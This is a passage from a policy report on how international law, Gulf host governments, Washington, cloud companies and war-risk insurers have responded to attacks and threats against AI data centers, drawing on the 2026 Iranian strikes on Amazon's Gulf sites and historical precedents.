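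A commercial training run would probably fail the military objective test. No army is using the chips, so the attacker would have to argue from purpose and claim that armed forces will use the site later. A general expectation that advanced AI will be useful in war is too vague to support that claim. Moffet and Travers give a much more specific example, a data center with an explicit contract to host future military AI. Buzatu notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta have all loosened their restrictions on military use, so more runs may come close to meeting the test. Even then, a promise to deliver finished weights to an army is weaker evidence than a plan to run military systems in the building, because the army may use the weights somewhere else.

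A government takeover of the kind Delaney expects would weaken the data centers' protection, because they would be easier to classify as military objectives if Washington took charge for military reasons.

The fear that a developer will lose control of its model fits the test worst. A company that might accidentally release a dangerous system is not contributing to anyone's military action, however reckless it is. An attacker that acted on this fear might win some sympathy from states that share it, but the attack would be harder to justify legally than the bombing of a military AI program during a war.

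### What the owner can recover from the attacker

The owner of a destroyed data center is not the victim of the attack under the UN Charter, even though it has lost the building. Its claims against the host state and its own insurers are a separate matter. The precedents for a claim against the attacker are poor, and the best known is more than a century old.

In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut undersea telegraph cables along the coast of Cuba, then a Spanish colony, and destroyed a cable house on land. The cables belonged to a British company, and Britain was neutral. Britain later claimed the repair costs, just under £8,175, on the company's behalf. A tribunal rejected the claim in *Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company, Limited (Great Britain) v. United States* (1923).

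The tribunal gave more weight to the company's work than to its nationality. Under its concessions, the company had to carry Spanish official messages free of charge. The Spanish government appointed its managers and could block any private message that threatened the state, and it had wanted some of the cables to connect strategic points on the island. The tribunal concluded that the company was in effect a Spanish public service and that the navy had been entitled to cut its cables. Only Spain might have owed the company money.

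On the same day, the tribunal decided a companion case, *Eastern Extension, Australasia and China Telegraph Company, Ltd. v. United States* (1923), about cables the Americans had cut in Manila Bay. It held that neutrals who help a belligerent, such as by carrying its dispatches, remain neutral, but their action takes on a "hostile character". It also found that the company had knowingly accepted the risk in exchange for a partial monopoly and tax exemptions. Britain objected that the United States had paid a French cable company for similar damage. The tribunal replied that a government may favor whomever it likes, and that the French cables had been useful to the US Navy.

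*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel 2026) applies the Cuban case to the Amazon strikes and concludes that claims by companies against the attacking state are very unlikely to succeed. Companies probably won't recover any money, but the Cuban case is a narrow precedent. The Americans cut the cables in enemy waters during a declared war, and nobody disputed the military value of doing so. The navy cut even the cable from Manila to British Hong Kong at the Spanish end. The owner of a data center that has no proven military work and is in a country at peace has a much stronger claim than the cable companies had. Stargate UAE would fall somewhere in between. It would have close ties to the Emirati state, as the cable companies had to Spain, but those ties would help the attacker's legal case only if the attacker and the UAE were at war.

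The second precedent is closer to a MAIM strike, because the United States acted on a suspicion about what a private factory was making. On August 20, 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States fired cruise missiles at the El-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. President Clinton said the plant was associated with Osama bin Laden's network and was making an ingredient of nerve gas. The plant belonged to a Sudanese company whose main owner was Salah Idris, a Sudanese-born Saudi banker who had bought his shares five months earlier for $18 million. According to Idris, the plant made more than half of the medicines used in Sudan and had no connection to bin Laden or chemical weapons. He also said the Americans did not know who owned the plant when they attacked it, but found out within three days.

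Idris and the company tried almost every route to compensation available in the United States. The CIA refused to compensate them, and a bill in Congress died in committee. They sued for $50 million under the constitutional rule that the government must pay for private property it takes. The trial court held that the president's decision had made the plant enemy property and that judges could not review that decision. The Federal Circuit also ruled against the owners in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States* (2004), holding that the claim raised a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress.

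A second lawsuit ended with the D.C. Circuit's decision in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010). By then the owners had stopped asking for money and wanted a declaration that the United States had broken international law by not paying them, and a retraction of the claims that tied them to terrorism. All nine judges voted against them, though four gave different reasons from the majority's. Even assuming the owners' account was true, the majority held that a court could not judge whether a military strike had been a mistake. It expressly left open whether international law requires compensation for a mistaken strike.

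El-Shifa therefore shows that an owner can expect little from the attacker's own courts, even in a democracy and even if the attack was a mistake. Suing in another country is usually no easier, because states are generally immune in each other's courts for what their armed forces do. The owner can then only hope that a government will take up its claim, as Britain did for the cable companies.

The company's nationality matters when a state claims for damage to it, but its shareholders' nationality matters less than Zolfaghari's threat suggests. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice held that such a claim normally belongs to the state where the company is incorporated, not to its shareholders' state. The United States could press a claim for Amazon, but it would have much more difficulty claiming for Microsoft's and Silver Lake's losses as shareholders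 in G42, an Emirati company. The UAE could claim for G42 and for the violation of its own territory.

Such claims sometimes succeed, usually after the attacker has lost. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council made Iraq compensate companies, as well as governments and individuals, out of its oil revenue. That is unlikely to happen to China or the United States, since either could veto it. A great power that destroyed a data center would therefore have little reason to expect to pay compensation, even if it turned out to have been wrong about the training run. This makes the threat somewhat cheaper to carry out and gives the owner a reason to take it seriously.

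## How do host states and their protectors react?

A strike on a foreign-owned data center is legally an attack on the host state, so the host's government has to decide how to respond to a threat. It can restrict the project or send the company away. It can also spread out and harden the buildings, buy air defenses, ask a stronger state for protection, or try to satisfy the state making the threat. The Gulf states tried all of these in 2026 except, apparently, restricting the companies. But Iran was bombarding whole countries, and data centers were a small part of the damage, so few of these decisions were about data centers in particular.

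### What Gulf governments said

On March 1, the day drones hit Amazon's buildings, the foreign ministers of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) held an emergency meeting by video. The GCC is a bloc of six Arab monarchies, including the UAE, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. According to Qatar News Agency's *50th Extraordinary GCC Ministerial Council Issues Statement Following Iranian Attacks* (2026), the ministers declared that an attack on one member was an attack on all, and reserved the right to respond in self-defense. They condemned strikes on civilian facilities, service sites and residential areas, but did not mention data centers. Seventeen days later, ministers from a wider group of Arab and Islamic countries met in Riyadh. Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint statement issued by the consultative ministerial meeting of the foreign ministers* (2026) lists oil facilities, desalination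 plants and airports as civilian infrastructure Iran had hit, but not data centers.

On March 8, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in its *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) that the country was "in a state of defense." It said Iran had launched more than 1,400 missiles and drones at Emirati infrastructure and civilian sites, and that the UAE did not want to be drawn into an escalation. The Emirati newspaper Aletihad reported that the UAE also summoned the Iranian ambassador and rejected any justification for the attacks. On May 4, after a new attack injured three Indian nationals, the ministry said the UAE would not tolerate threats to its security under any circumstances.

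Bahrain gave even less detail. When a fire broke out on April 1, probably at Amazon's site, the country's interior ministry wrote only that crews were putting it out "in a facility of a company". Virgin Radio Dubai's *Fire breaks out at company facility in Bahrain after Iranian attack* (2026) reproduces the post. The ministry did not describe the extent of the damage either, according to Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026).

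These governments may have stayed silent because they had advertised themselves as safe places to build, or because they had burning oil terminals and damaged airports to deal with. They treated the data centers as ordinary civilian buildings on their territory and did not publicly blame the tenants for attracting the drones. Their response offers little encouragement to a state that wants a host to turn against a company.

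### Restricting the company or satisfying the attacker

There seems to be no public report that the UAE or Bahrain asked Amazon or any other technology company to leave or to stop working for the American military, though they may have asked privately. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, argues that Washington should inform and consult a host state before American forces use commercial data centers on its soil to select targets. According to the article, this did not happen before the war. The article assumes that Amazon's Gulf data centers processed American targeting data, which nobody has publicly confirmed. Its argument for consultation holds even if they did not, because a host cannot object to military work it does not know about.

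The UAE moved closer to the United States after the attacks. Reem Al-Hashimy, its minister for international cooperation, told Australia's ABC that they had strengthened its resolve to keep close ties with Washington, and she rejected suggestions that it might reconsider hosting American bases, according to MEAWW's *'Doubling down on our friends'* (2026). Expelling Amazon would have gained the UAE little, because Iran had not offered to spare the country in return. The clearest recent example of a host restricting data center customers is still Malaysia, which advised operators to drop blacklisted companies under American economic pressure, not military force.

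The Gulf states did try to satisfy Iran on a different matter by assuring Tehran that nobody would launch attacks on it from their territory. On March 1 the GCC ministers complained that Iran was attacking them despite this assurance. Iran even hit Oman, whose mediation the ministers praised in the same statement.

That is discouraging for any host that hopes promises will keep it out of trouble. But Iran had some reason to doubt these promises, since several of the countries hosted American forces, and it had more reason as the war went on. According to The Times of Israel's *Israel ties made UAE 'a major target' for Iranians*, an Arab diplomat confirmed reports that the UAE had carried out some attacks on Iran, although it had publicly insisted it would not. A host would be easier to believe if it could visibly meet a narrow demand, for instance by cutting power to one building.

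Diplomacy continued after the fighting slowed. A photograph in Freer's *In America First era, Persian Gulf states beef up security* (2026) shows Saudi Arabia's defense minister in Tehran on October 26 with Pakistan's army chief and the head of Turkish intelligence to meet Iran's president. Chatham House's *A new security strategy for the Gulf Arab states* (2026) proposes a non-aggression pact between Iran and the Gulf states. Such a pact would require Iran to leave alone any data center in those states, regardless of who owned it or what it was computing.

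### Spreading and hardening the Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE's most specific response to the danger facing data centers is its plan to redesign the 5-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate UAE. Emirati officials began reviewing their AI infrastructure soon after the first Iranian attacks, according to a September 11 Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report relies on six unnamed people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives.

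Four of the six sources said that the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus of 26 square kilometers. The authorities are considering building some of them underground. Two sources added that facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert but has mountains in the northern and northeastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Three sources said that the new design includes interceptors against drones and missiles, and equipment to jam them. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling.

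The first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, is to go ahead at its current site, with some changes to protect it from the air. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site in Iran's April video is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war. Iran has therefore already located the part of the project that will move least.

None of this is official. Reuters could not determine how close the Emiratis were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 said only that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" against the security standards expected of critical infrastructure. That statement is consistent with the sources' account but does not confirm it.

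The redesign would protect the UAE's investment better than it would protect a single training run. If the remaining 4 gigawatts were split equally among eight sites, each would have 500 megawatts. That is more than twice what OpenAI's data center in Abilene was using in December 2025, so each site could host a large training run by itself. A strike on one site would leave the other seven intact but stop the run there. The developer could keep the run going by splitting it among several sites, or restart it elsewhere if enough machines were kept free.

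Building data centers underground also has limits. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the operator has to release outside. Rock may protect the chips, but the cooling equipment, transformers and power lines remain at least partly exposed. Brookings warns that underground construction, jamming and air defenses are expensive and may not reliably stop long attacks by cheap drones or the loss of the power supply. The mountain sites might still have a legal benefit, because an attacker would find it harder to justify bombing the ordinary sites if the UAE kept its military computing only in the mountains.

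Other proposals aim to keep digital services running after a data center is lost. In *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, Atalan suggests that the Gulf states provide backup computing for each other, so that customers of a damaged Emirati site could switch to one in Saudi Arabia or Qatar. He also wants governments to classify AI campuses, and the cables and power systems that serve them, as critical infrastructure with its own security standards and emergency plans. He points out that the physical security of Amazon's data centers is designed mainly to keep out intruders. He expects the war to delay and diversify Gulf AI projects but not end them.

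The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that states keep some emergency computing abroad in "AI embassies", facilities that they control in another country. But according to Responsible Statecraft, the Gulf states had required sensitive public data to stay within their borders, so government agencies could not legally comply when cloud companies told customers to move their data elsewhere. A host with such laws has to change them before a war starts if it wants to use backups abroad.

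Such backups suit banks and ministries, but a developer that has lost 100,000 chips needs another cluster of about that size, and no Gulf neighbor is likely to keep one idle.

### Air defenses from several friends

The UAE also has to shoot down whatever an attacker launches. By the April ceasefire, Iran had fired around 550 ballistic and cruise missiles and more than 2,200 drones at it, according to Emirati defense ministry figures in Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* (2026). The Emiratis and their partners intercepted most of them. Israel's prime minister sent an Iron Dome air defense battery and several dozen soldiers to operate it early in the war, after a call with Mohamed bin Zayed. One Israeli official said Israel had never before sent such a battery to another country, and another said the battery shot down dozens of Iranian missiles. The Israeli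 air force also bombed short-range missiles in southern Iran before they could be fired at the Gulf. Emirati officials said the United States, France, Britain, Italy and Australia also helped.

The UAE used the pause in the fighting to prepare for more. By mid-May it was adding drone defenses and physical barriers with Israeli help, according to the Washington Examiner's *UAE boosts ties with Israel to shore up anti-drone defenses* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute reports that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar each signed a new defense agreement with Ukraine in April because of Ukraine's battlefield experience and defense technology.

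Such defenses can protect a country from the worst of a bombardment but still fail to protect a data center. If the UAE stopped 99 percent of 2,200 drones, 22 would get through, and on March 1 a few were enough to put Amazon's cloud region out of service for months. But Iran did not concentrate its attacks on computing, so nobody knows how well an air-defense battery stationed beside a data center would protect it. Defenses that a host buys against Iranian drones would be less useful against Chinese or American missiles, and useless against a cyberattack.

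A host state's ties to a protector can also make it a target. Yoel Guzansky, an Israeli researcher, told The Times of Israel that many people blamed Israel for making the UAE a target. But the Emirati officials who spoke to Axios were grateful, and one said that the war had shown "who our real friends are". At least during the missile attacks, they had decided that the protection was worth the added risk.

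### TSMC and a threat from an ally

Taiwan had to respond to a different kind of threat, one discussed by friendly Americans. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's AI chips. In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris (2021) proposed that the United States and Taiwan deter a Chinese invasion by planning to destroy TSMC's factories if China attacked, and by letting Beijing know. An invasion would then leave China with a poorer island and without chips that its own industry depended on.

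McKinney and Harris saw that Beijing might not believe Taiwan would wreck its own most valuable industry. They suggested a mechanism that would automatically destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed, and a plan to evacuate the engineers so that China could not use them to rebuild the industry. They admitted the policy would be painful for Taiwan, but thought a war between the United States and China would be worse.

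The idea reached a wider audience in May 2023, when Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, told a conference in California that one option people were discussing was to warn China that "we're going to blow up TSMC" if it invaded Taiwan. He did not endorse the option and acknowledged that the Taiwanese disliked it. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official on the same panel, objected that losing TSMC's factories would do enormous damage to the world economy.

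A few days later, Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, rejected the idea of destroying TSMC's factories. He said that the armed forces' duty was to defend Taiwan and that they would not tolerate anyone blowing up its facilities. He treated an attack on the privately owned factories as a matter for the armed forces, and made no exception for the United States, Taiwan's most important supporter.

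TSMC could not have prevented the explosion, because only Beijing could meet the demand, which was to stay away. In this respect the proposal resembles Iran's threats to American companies more than a threat meant to stop a training run. Taiwan had an unusually strong reason to accept the proposal, which was meant to save it from conquest. If a host objects even in that situation, Malaysia would probably object at least as strongly to an American threat against a Chinese developer's cluster in Johor.

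Still, Chiu was answering one congressman's remark about an option the American government had not adopted. He risked nothing by answering as he did, and his answer does not show what Taiwan would do if Washington made the threat officially and tied it to weapons deliveries.

Taiwanese officials and TSMC had already made a less violent argument to the same effect. In 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said there was no need to destroy the factories because they could not keep producing without foreign equipment and components. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would make the factories inoperable. A host that wants to avert a strike can make the same argument about data centers, which also depend on foreign suppliers, but the argument is weaker there because chips already delivered keep working for years.

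### American flags on Kuwaiti tankers

The United States has once before given foreign-owned property American nationality to protect it. In the 1980s Iran and Iraq were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, and Iran singled out those trading with Kuwait, which was helping to finance Iraq's war. Late in 1986 Kuwait asked both superpowers for help. The Soviet Union leased Kuwait three tankers. The United States did not want the Soviet Union to become the Gulf's protector, so in March 1987 it agreed to put 11 Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag and escort them with warships. A new Delaware company became the tankers' registered owner and American captains took command, but the ships went on carrying Kuwait's oil.

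Sailing under the American flag did not keep the tankers safe. On July 24, 1987, the Bridgeton hit a mine while sailing in the first convoy. It was large enough to carry on, and its escorts followed behind it because a mine could have sunk them. In October a missile hit the Sea Isle City in Kuwaiti waters, after its navy escort had ended. The United States responded with the first of the attacks that the International Court of Justice later examined in the *Oil Platforms* case. After a mine nearly sank an American frigate in April 1988, the US Navy also sank or damaged several Iranian vessels. That July an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

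The operation achieved its narrow aim fairly well. Most convoys arrived safely, and Kuwait continued to export oil. But Iran's attacks on Gulf shipping roughly doubled between 1986 and 1987, mostly against ships without an escort. The commitment also grew in April 1988, when President Reagan allowed the navy to help other neutral ships that came under attack and asked for assistance.

A government could copy parts of this for data centers by drawing up a short list of protected sites, stationing its own air defenses there and announcing that it would retaliate for any attack. It could not reflag a data center, because a building in Abu Dhabi remains on Emirati territory whatever company owns it. A data center would also need protection every day it operates, not just for a few days at a time like a convoy, and it cannot move to avoid a threat. If Iran's behavior in 1987 is a guide, an attacker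 might respond by hitting sites that are not on the list.

Kuwait gained leverage because it could turn to a second superpower, and a Gulf state that hosts computing can likewise point to China as an alternative. But such a state cannot easily get Chinese protection for a data center full of American chips, particularly if China is making the threat.

### What Washington has promised

Present American commitments to the Gulf states fall well short of a mutual defense treaty.

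| State | Main commitment | What it provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qatar | Executive order of October 2025 | Treats an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to American peace and security, and allows a military response |
| Bahrain | Security agreement of 2023 | Immediate high-level consultation if another state attacks or threatens Bahrain |
| Saudi Arabia | Strategic defense agreement of November 2025 | Closer military cooperation and arms sales, with no published promise to fight |
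| UAE | Defense cooperation agreement of 1994, updated in 2019 | Joint training, American equipment stored in the UAE and transfers of advanced weapons |

The UAE has been a "Major Defense Partner" of the United States since 2024, and the two countries signed a letter of intent on a broader partnership in 2025, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation*. The embassy does not describe either step there as a promise to defend the country.

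None of these commitments is known to cover the property of American companies as such. Qatar's comes closest, because a privately owned data center could count as critical infrastructure, especially if Qatar had formally classified it that way, as Atalan recommends. Even then, the protection would depend on the data center's importance to Qatar, so a Chinese-owned one might qualify as easily as Amazon's. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* calls the promise non-binding, and a future president could revoke the order. Iran attacked Qatar along with its neighbors in 2026 despite the order, but the United States was already bombing Iran by then, so the order could add little deterrence.

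Some Gulf leaders hoped that hosting data centers would win them American protection. Just before the war, Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations told Semafor that "AI is the mother of all insurance policies". Washington has an official stake in the Abu Dhabi campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce says builds on an agreement between the two governments called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. But hosting data centers did not prevent the attacks on Amazon. It is hard to tell whether it brought the UAE more help afterwards, because the United States had bases and troops there that it would have defended anyway.

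### What Washington did in 2026

On March 31, after the IRGC threatened 18 companies by name, an unnamed White House official said the US military was prepared to stop any Iranian attack and pointed to a 90 percent drop in Iran's missile and drone launches (ThePrint, *US ready to thwart Iran attacks after IRGC threats to American firms*, 2026). The next day, an Iranian attack reportedly damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain. The official may have been right about the drop, but it offers little reassurance to owners because a single drone can disable a building.

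In a joint statement published by Aletihad, the United States and six Arab governments condemned Iran for attacking the sovereign territory of countries across the region and damaging civilian infrastructure. This follows the ordinary legal view that the injured parties are the states Iran hit. The United States does not seem to have publicly treated the damage to Amazon's data centers as an attack on itself, or to have described any strike on Iran as retaliation for it.

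In June Washington signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran that did not address the Gulf states' concerns about Iranian missiles and the armed groups Iran supports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio flew to Abu Dhabi the following week and, according to his spokesman, "reaffirmed the US commitment to the security of the Emirates". Aaj TV's *Rubio commits to UAE security, discusses Iran-US deal with Emirati leader* (2026) also reports that experts saw Gulf leaders growing wary of an ally that had left them exposed. In July Washington made it easier to export AI chips and military equipment to the UAE. The UAE apparently received no new promise about its data centers.

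Several analysts expect the Gulf states to depend less on Washington. *How the Iran War Forced the Gulf to Rethink Its Security* (Hellyer, 2026) argues that they have little choice but to build a credible system of collective security. Freer sees them strengthening the GCC because they recognize that American power in the region is declining, a process that began several years before the war. Chatham House would keep the United States mainly as an adviser. If the Gulf states do build a collective defense, an attacker would have to consider the response of all six GCC members as well as Washington's. They are still far from that. The GCC's ministers declared that an attack on one was an attack on all, but no joint military response by the six is known to have followed.

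### Should the United States promise to defend data centers?

Emily Harding, a vice president at the American think tank CSIS, wants Washington to go much further. In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, she calls for a declared policy of treating an attack on the property of critical American companies as an attack on the country itself. She would not specify which companies the policy covers, so attackers would have to assume it might cover any of them. Washington would meet the first test of the policy with "decisive force". She also proposes sharing more intelligence with the companies and having the government act as a backup insurer if private insurers do not cover acts of war.

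Her argument starts from the fact that technology companies increasingly do work that armies depend on but have no air defenses or intelligence agencies of their own. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe this gap in protection more generally in *AI Security Priorities*. Private companies own the most valuable AI systems, and the government has made no clear commitment to protect them or to punish an attack, so a hostile state may reasonably conclude that sabotage is worth the risk.

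Brookings has the opposite worry, that the United States may have to promise to defend the countries that host AI clusters if enough hard-to-replace ones accumulate abroad. Its dependence on Taiwanese chips has given it a stake in Taiwan in a similar way. Brookings thinks AI computing is unlikely to become as concentrated as chipmaking. But CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, by two of Harding's colleagues, predicted just before the war that computing would tie the United States to the Gulf much more closely than Washington admits in its official strategy. The strategy, published in 2025, describes the region as declining in importance.

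The tanker operation gives some support to both sides. American protection kept foreign assets working in a war zone, but a promise to protect 11 ships grew into a series of battles. Harding's policy would promise much more, since it would cover unnamed companies wherever they build. It would also encourage them to build in dangerous places, because taxpayers and soldiers would bear part of the risk. A backup insurance scheme would strengthen that incentive unless the government charged a premium that reflected the danger.

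The policy probably would not have saved Amazon's data centers either. When the drones hit them, the United States was already at war with Iran and had killed its supreme leader, so a promise of decisive force would hardly have changed Iran's calculation. The policy is better suited to a state at peace with the United States, such as China, which has much to lose by starting a war. But carrying out the promise against China would be much more dangerous. A Chinese leader might doubt that the United States would fight a nuclear power over a building in Abu Dhabi, just as Schelling's French acquaintances doubted that it would fight for France.

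Gekker and colleagues suggest a more cautious design. The government would first draw up a detailed, mostly secret plan matching kinds of attack to responses such as sanctions or diplomatic measures, then publish a short, less specific warning. They caution that naming AI assets as strategic could reveal to enemies which ones are valuable and vulnerable. This danger is smaller for Stargate UAE, whose location Iran has already broadcast, than for little-known sites.

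For data centers in third countries, a promise to help defend the host if it asks would be easier to justify than a promise based on a company's nationality. It would have a sound legal basis, and it would leave the decision to escalate partly with the government whose citizens live near the data center. That government might decide not to ask. Abu Dhabi, for example, could prefer to end a training run quietly and avoid a war between China and the United States on its territory. Under Harding's policy, Washington would have committed itself to respond anyway.

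China could also adopt Harding's rule. If Beijing announced that an attack on a Chinese company's assets was an attack on China, an American strike on ByteDance's rented cluster in Malaysia would become a direct confrontation between nuclear powers, even though another company owned the chips. Washington would find it hard to call this unreasonable after making the same announcement, and it would be less able to threaten a dangerous training run abroad.

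## How do companies, lenders and insurers react?

A company that owns or rents a data center can respond to a threat by moving its work elsewhere, delaying a lease, or insuring against some of the risk. If enough companies and lenders take such steps, a threat alone could slow a project. The Gulf offers only a partial test of this idea because Iran did attack, and most known reactions followed real damage during a regional war.

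### Amazon and its customers

Early on, AWS advised customers to leave its Middle East regions, even if their machines still worked. It warned that "the broader operating environment in the Middle East remains unpredictable", according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*.

Amazon also stopped charging customers in both regions. It first waived a full month of usage charges, which Network World's *Amazon waives entire month’s AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026) calls highly unusual. At the end of April, with 31 services still disrupted, it suspended billing, as Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reports. An Ars Technica article summarized on daily.dev put the waived charges at $150 million. That is about eight hours of AWS revenue, based on the $42.2 billion Haranas reports for the second quarter of 2026.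 Replacing the buildings and servers will cost more, but Amazon does not seem to have published a figure.

In its September update, AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (quoted in Dalatey (2026), *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored*). Much of its Bahrain and UAE regions was still offline, but AWS has not abandoned either country. It is replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE, according to a notice copied in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*.

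Some customers moved their work very quickly, and Careem, a Dubai company best known for ride-hailing, did so overnight. Atalan reports that Indian data center companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts of capacity within a couple of weeks, and that AWS and Microsoft were exploring ways to redirect work from Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Oman to India and Singapore. The 500 megawatts is two and a half times the first stage of Stargate UAE, but inquiries don't commit a company to moving, and there seems to be no public figure for how much work moved. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, Soliman (2026) disputes the view that AI work in the Gulf belongs somewhere safer, a view he says spread quickly in Washington.

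### OpenAI's unsigned lease

OpenAI had not moved into its planned space at the Abu Dhabi campus when the war began. When the campus was announced in May 2025, officials said OpenAI would be its first tenant and would eventually take 20 percent of its 5 gigawatts of capacity, or 1 gigawatt, which is the planned size of Stargate UAE. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) that the deal "appears to be stalled" and that OpenAI had still not signed a lease, citing people familiar with the matter.

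OpenAI did not comment to the Journal. A few days earlier it had told Reuters that it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities" in the UAE, according to The Straits Times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can make progress on a project without committing to rent it.

OpenAI has kept doing business in Abu Dhabi, where its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements on November 2 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). One involves the investments of Mubadala, the state fund that owns part of G42. Lee describes the agreements as covering energy, investment and public services. They mainly concern the use of OpenAI's technology, much of which the company could supply from data centers in other countries. OpenAI has also been willing to sign very large leases elsewhere, including one in August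 for a 10-gigawatt campus owned by SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

OpenAI has not explained the delay, and Iran's April video is only one possible reason for it. Washington eased its chip rules for G42 only in July, the first 200 megawatts were unfinished, and OpenAI may be waiting for a lower rent if it expects its landlord to become more anxious. Even if the war is the reason, the damage to Amazon's buildings may have mattered more than the video. If the video did scare off OpenAI, it would be the best example so far of a threat that worked without being carried out, because Iran is not known to have hit the campus.

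### Projects that went ahead

Other companies went ahead with their plans. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* reported in late September that the conflict had not stopped data center investment in the region. According to CSIS, the Canadian asset manager Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would proceed. In October, Nvidia and the Saudi company Humain announced their program for about 27,000 chips.

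Microsoft has more to lose in the UAE than most American companies. Before the war, it announced $15.2 billion of investment there through 2029, including data centers. In the week of the first strikes, it said its regional operations had not been disrupted, and there seem to be no reports that it has withdrawn since. Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco did not answer Reuters' questions about the redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus, and SoftBank declined to comment.

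The war did change contract negotiations. Law360 found that negotiators were examining force majeure clauses much more closely. These clauses excuse a party from obligations that an extraordinary event beyond its control prevents it from performing. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that a general clause may require the event to have been unforeseeable. Anyone who signs a lease in Abu Dhabi now will have trouble claiming that war was unforeseeable, so the contract has to name war explicitly.

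Force majeure clauses could affect who complies with a threat. Suppose China gives a developer in Abu Dhabi a week to end a training run, and the developer obeys. A clause that covers war or hostilities may not cover a threat that wasn't carried out, in which case the developer still owes its rent. An order from the Emirati government would give it a better excuse, because many of these clauses cover government action. The developer might therefore quietly ask the government to order the shutdown.

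### Insuring a building against war

Ordinary property policies cover fires, storms and accidents but now routinely exclude war damage. Insurers can afford to cover fires because one warehouse fire does not usually cause another, so the premiums from thousands of buildings pay for the few that burn. In a war, one government can destroy hundreds of insured buildings within days, and insurers can learn little about future losses from past ones. British insurers agreed in 1937 to stop covering war damage on land, after the bombing of Spanish cities.

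Owners who want cover against attack buy it separately, usually as political violence insurance. The broadest policies cover riots, terrorism, civil war and war between states. They often exclude nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and seizure by the host government. Many war policies also exclude a war between any two of Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. An owner in Abu Dhabi could therefore be covered for an Iranian strike but lose that cover if a Chinese strike led to fighting between China and the United States.

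The best public figures on prices come from Joe Peiser, a senior executive at the insurance broker Aon, who was interviewed a month into the war for *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026). Before the war, a $100 million policy against war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year. By April 2 it cost $5 million. A data center developer could buy up to $3 billion of cover for a single property before the war, and Peiser indicated that the maximum had since fallen. These are one broker's figures for the whole region, from the worst weeks of the war, and prices may have come down since.

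The premium also gives a rough idea of how likely insurers thought an attack was:

premium ≈ (yearly chance of an attack × share of the value destroyed × insured value) + margin

The margin covers the insurer's expenses, profit and uncertainty. If there were no margin and every attack destroyed the whole building, a premium of 5 percent would imply one attack every 20 years, compared with one every 400 years before the war. The margin was probably large in April 2026, so insurers may have thought a total loss was much less likely than once in 20 years. An owner can therefore pay a high premium even when everyone involved expects the building to survive.

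For the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, budgeted at roughly $6 billion, full cover would have cost about $15 million a year at the old rate and $300 million at the new one. A site of that size might earn $4.8 billion a year when fully rented, so the higher premium would take about 6 percent of its revenue, a heavy expense but probably not enough to make the site unviable. The limit on cover is a bigger problem, because even the prewar maximum of $3 billion would have covered only half the site's cost.

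Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, have also become more cautious. An analyst quoted in Insurance Business' *War-risk withdrawals and rate hikes pressure Gulf reinsurance market* says they are "demanding higher premiums, tightening terms, and reducing capacity" in the Middle East and Africa, although most have plenty of capital. By contrast, Rosanes (2026), in *How aviation war risk cover survived the Middle East conflict intact*, reports that aircraft insurers mostly negotiated new premiums instead of issuing notices excluding the region, having learned from Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But planes are easier to insure than data centers because airlines can fly them out of a war zone.

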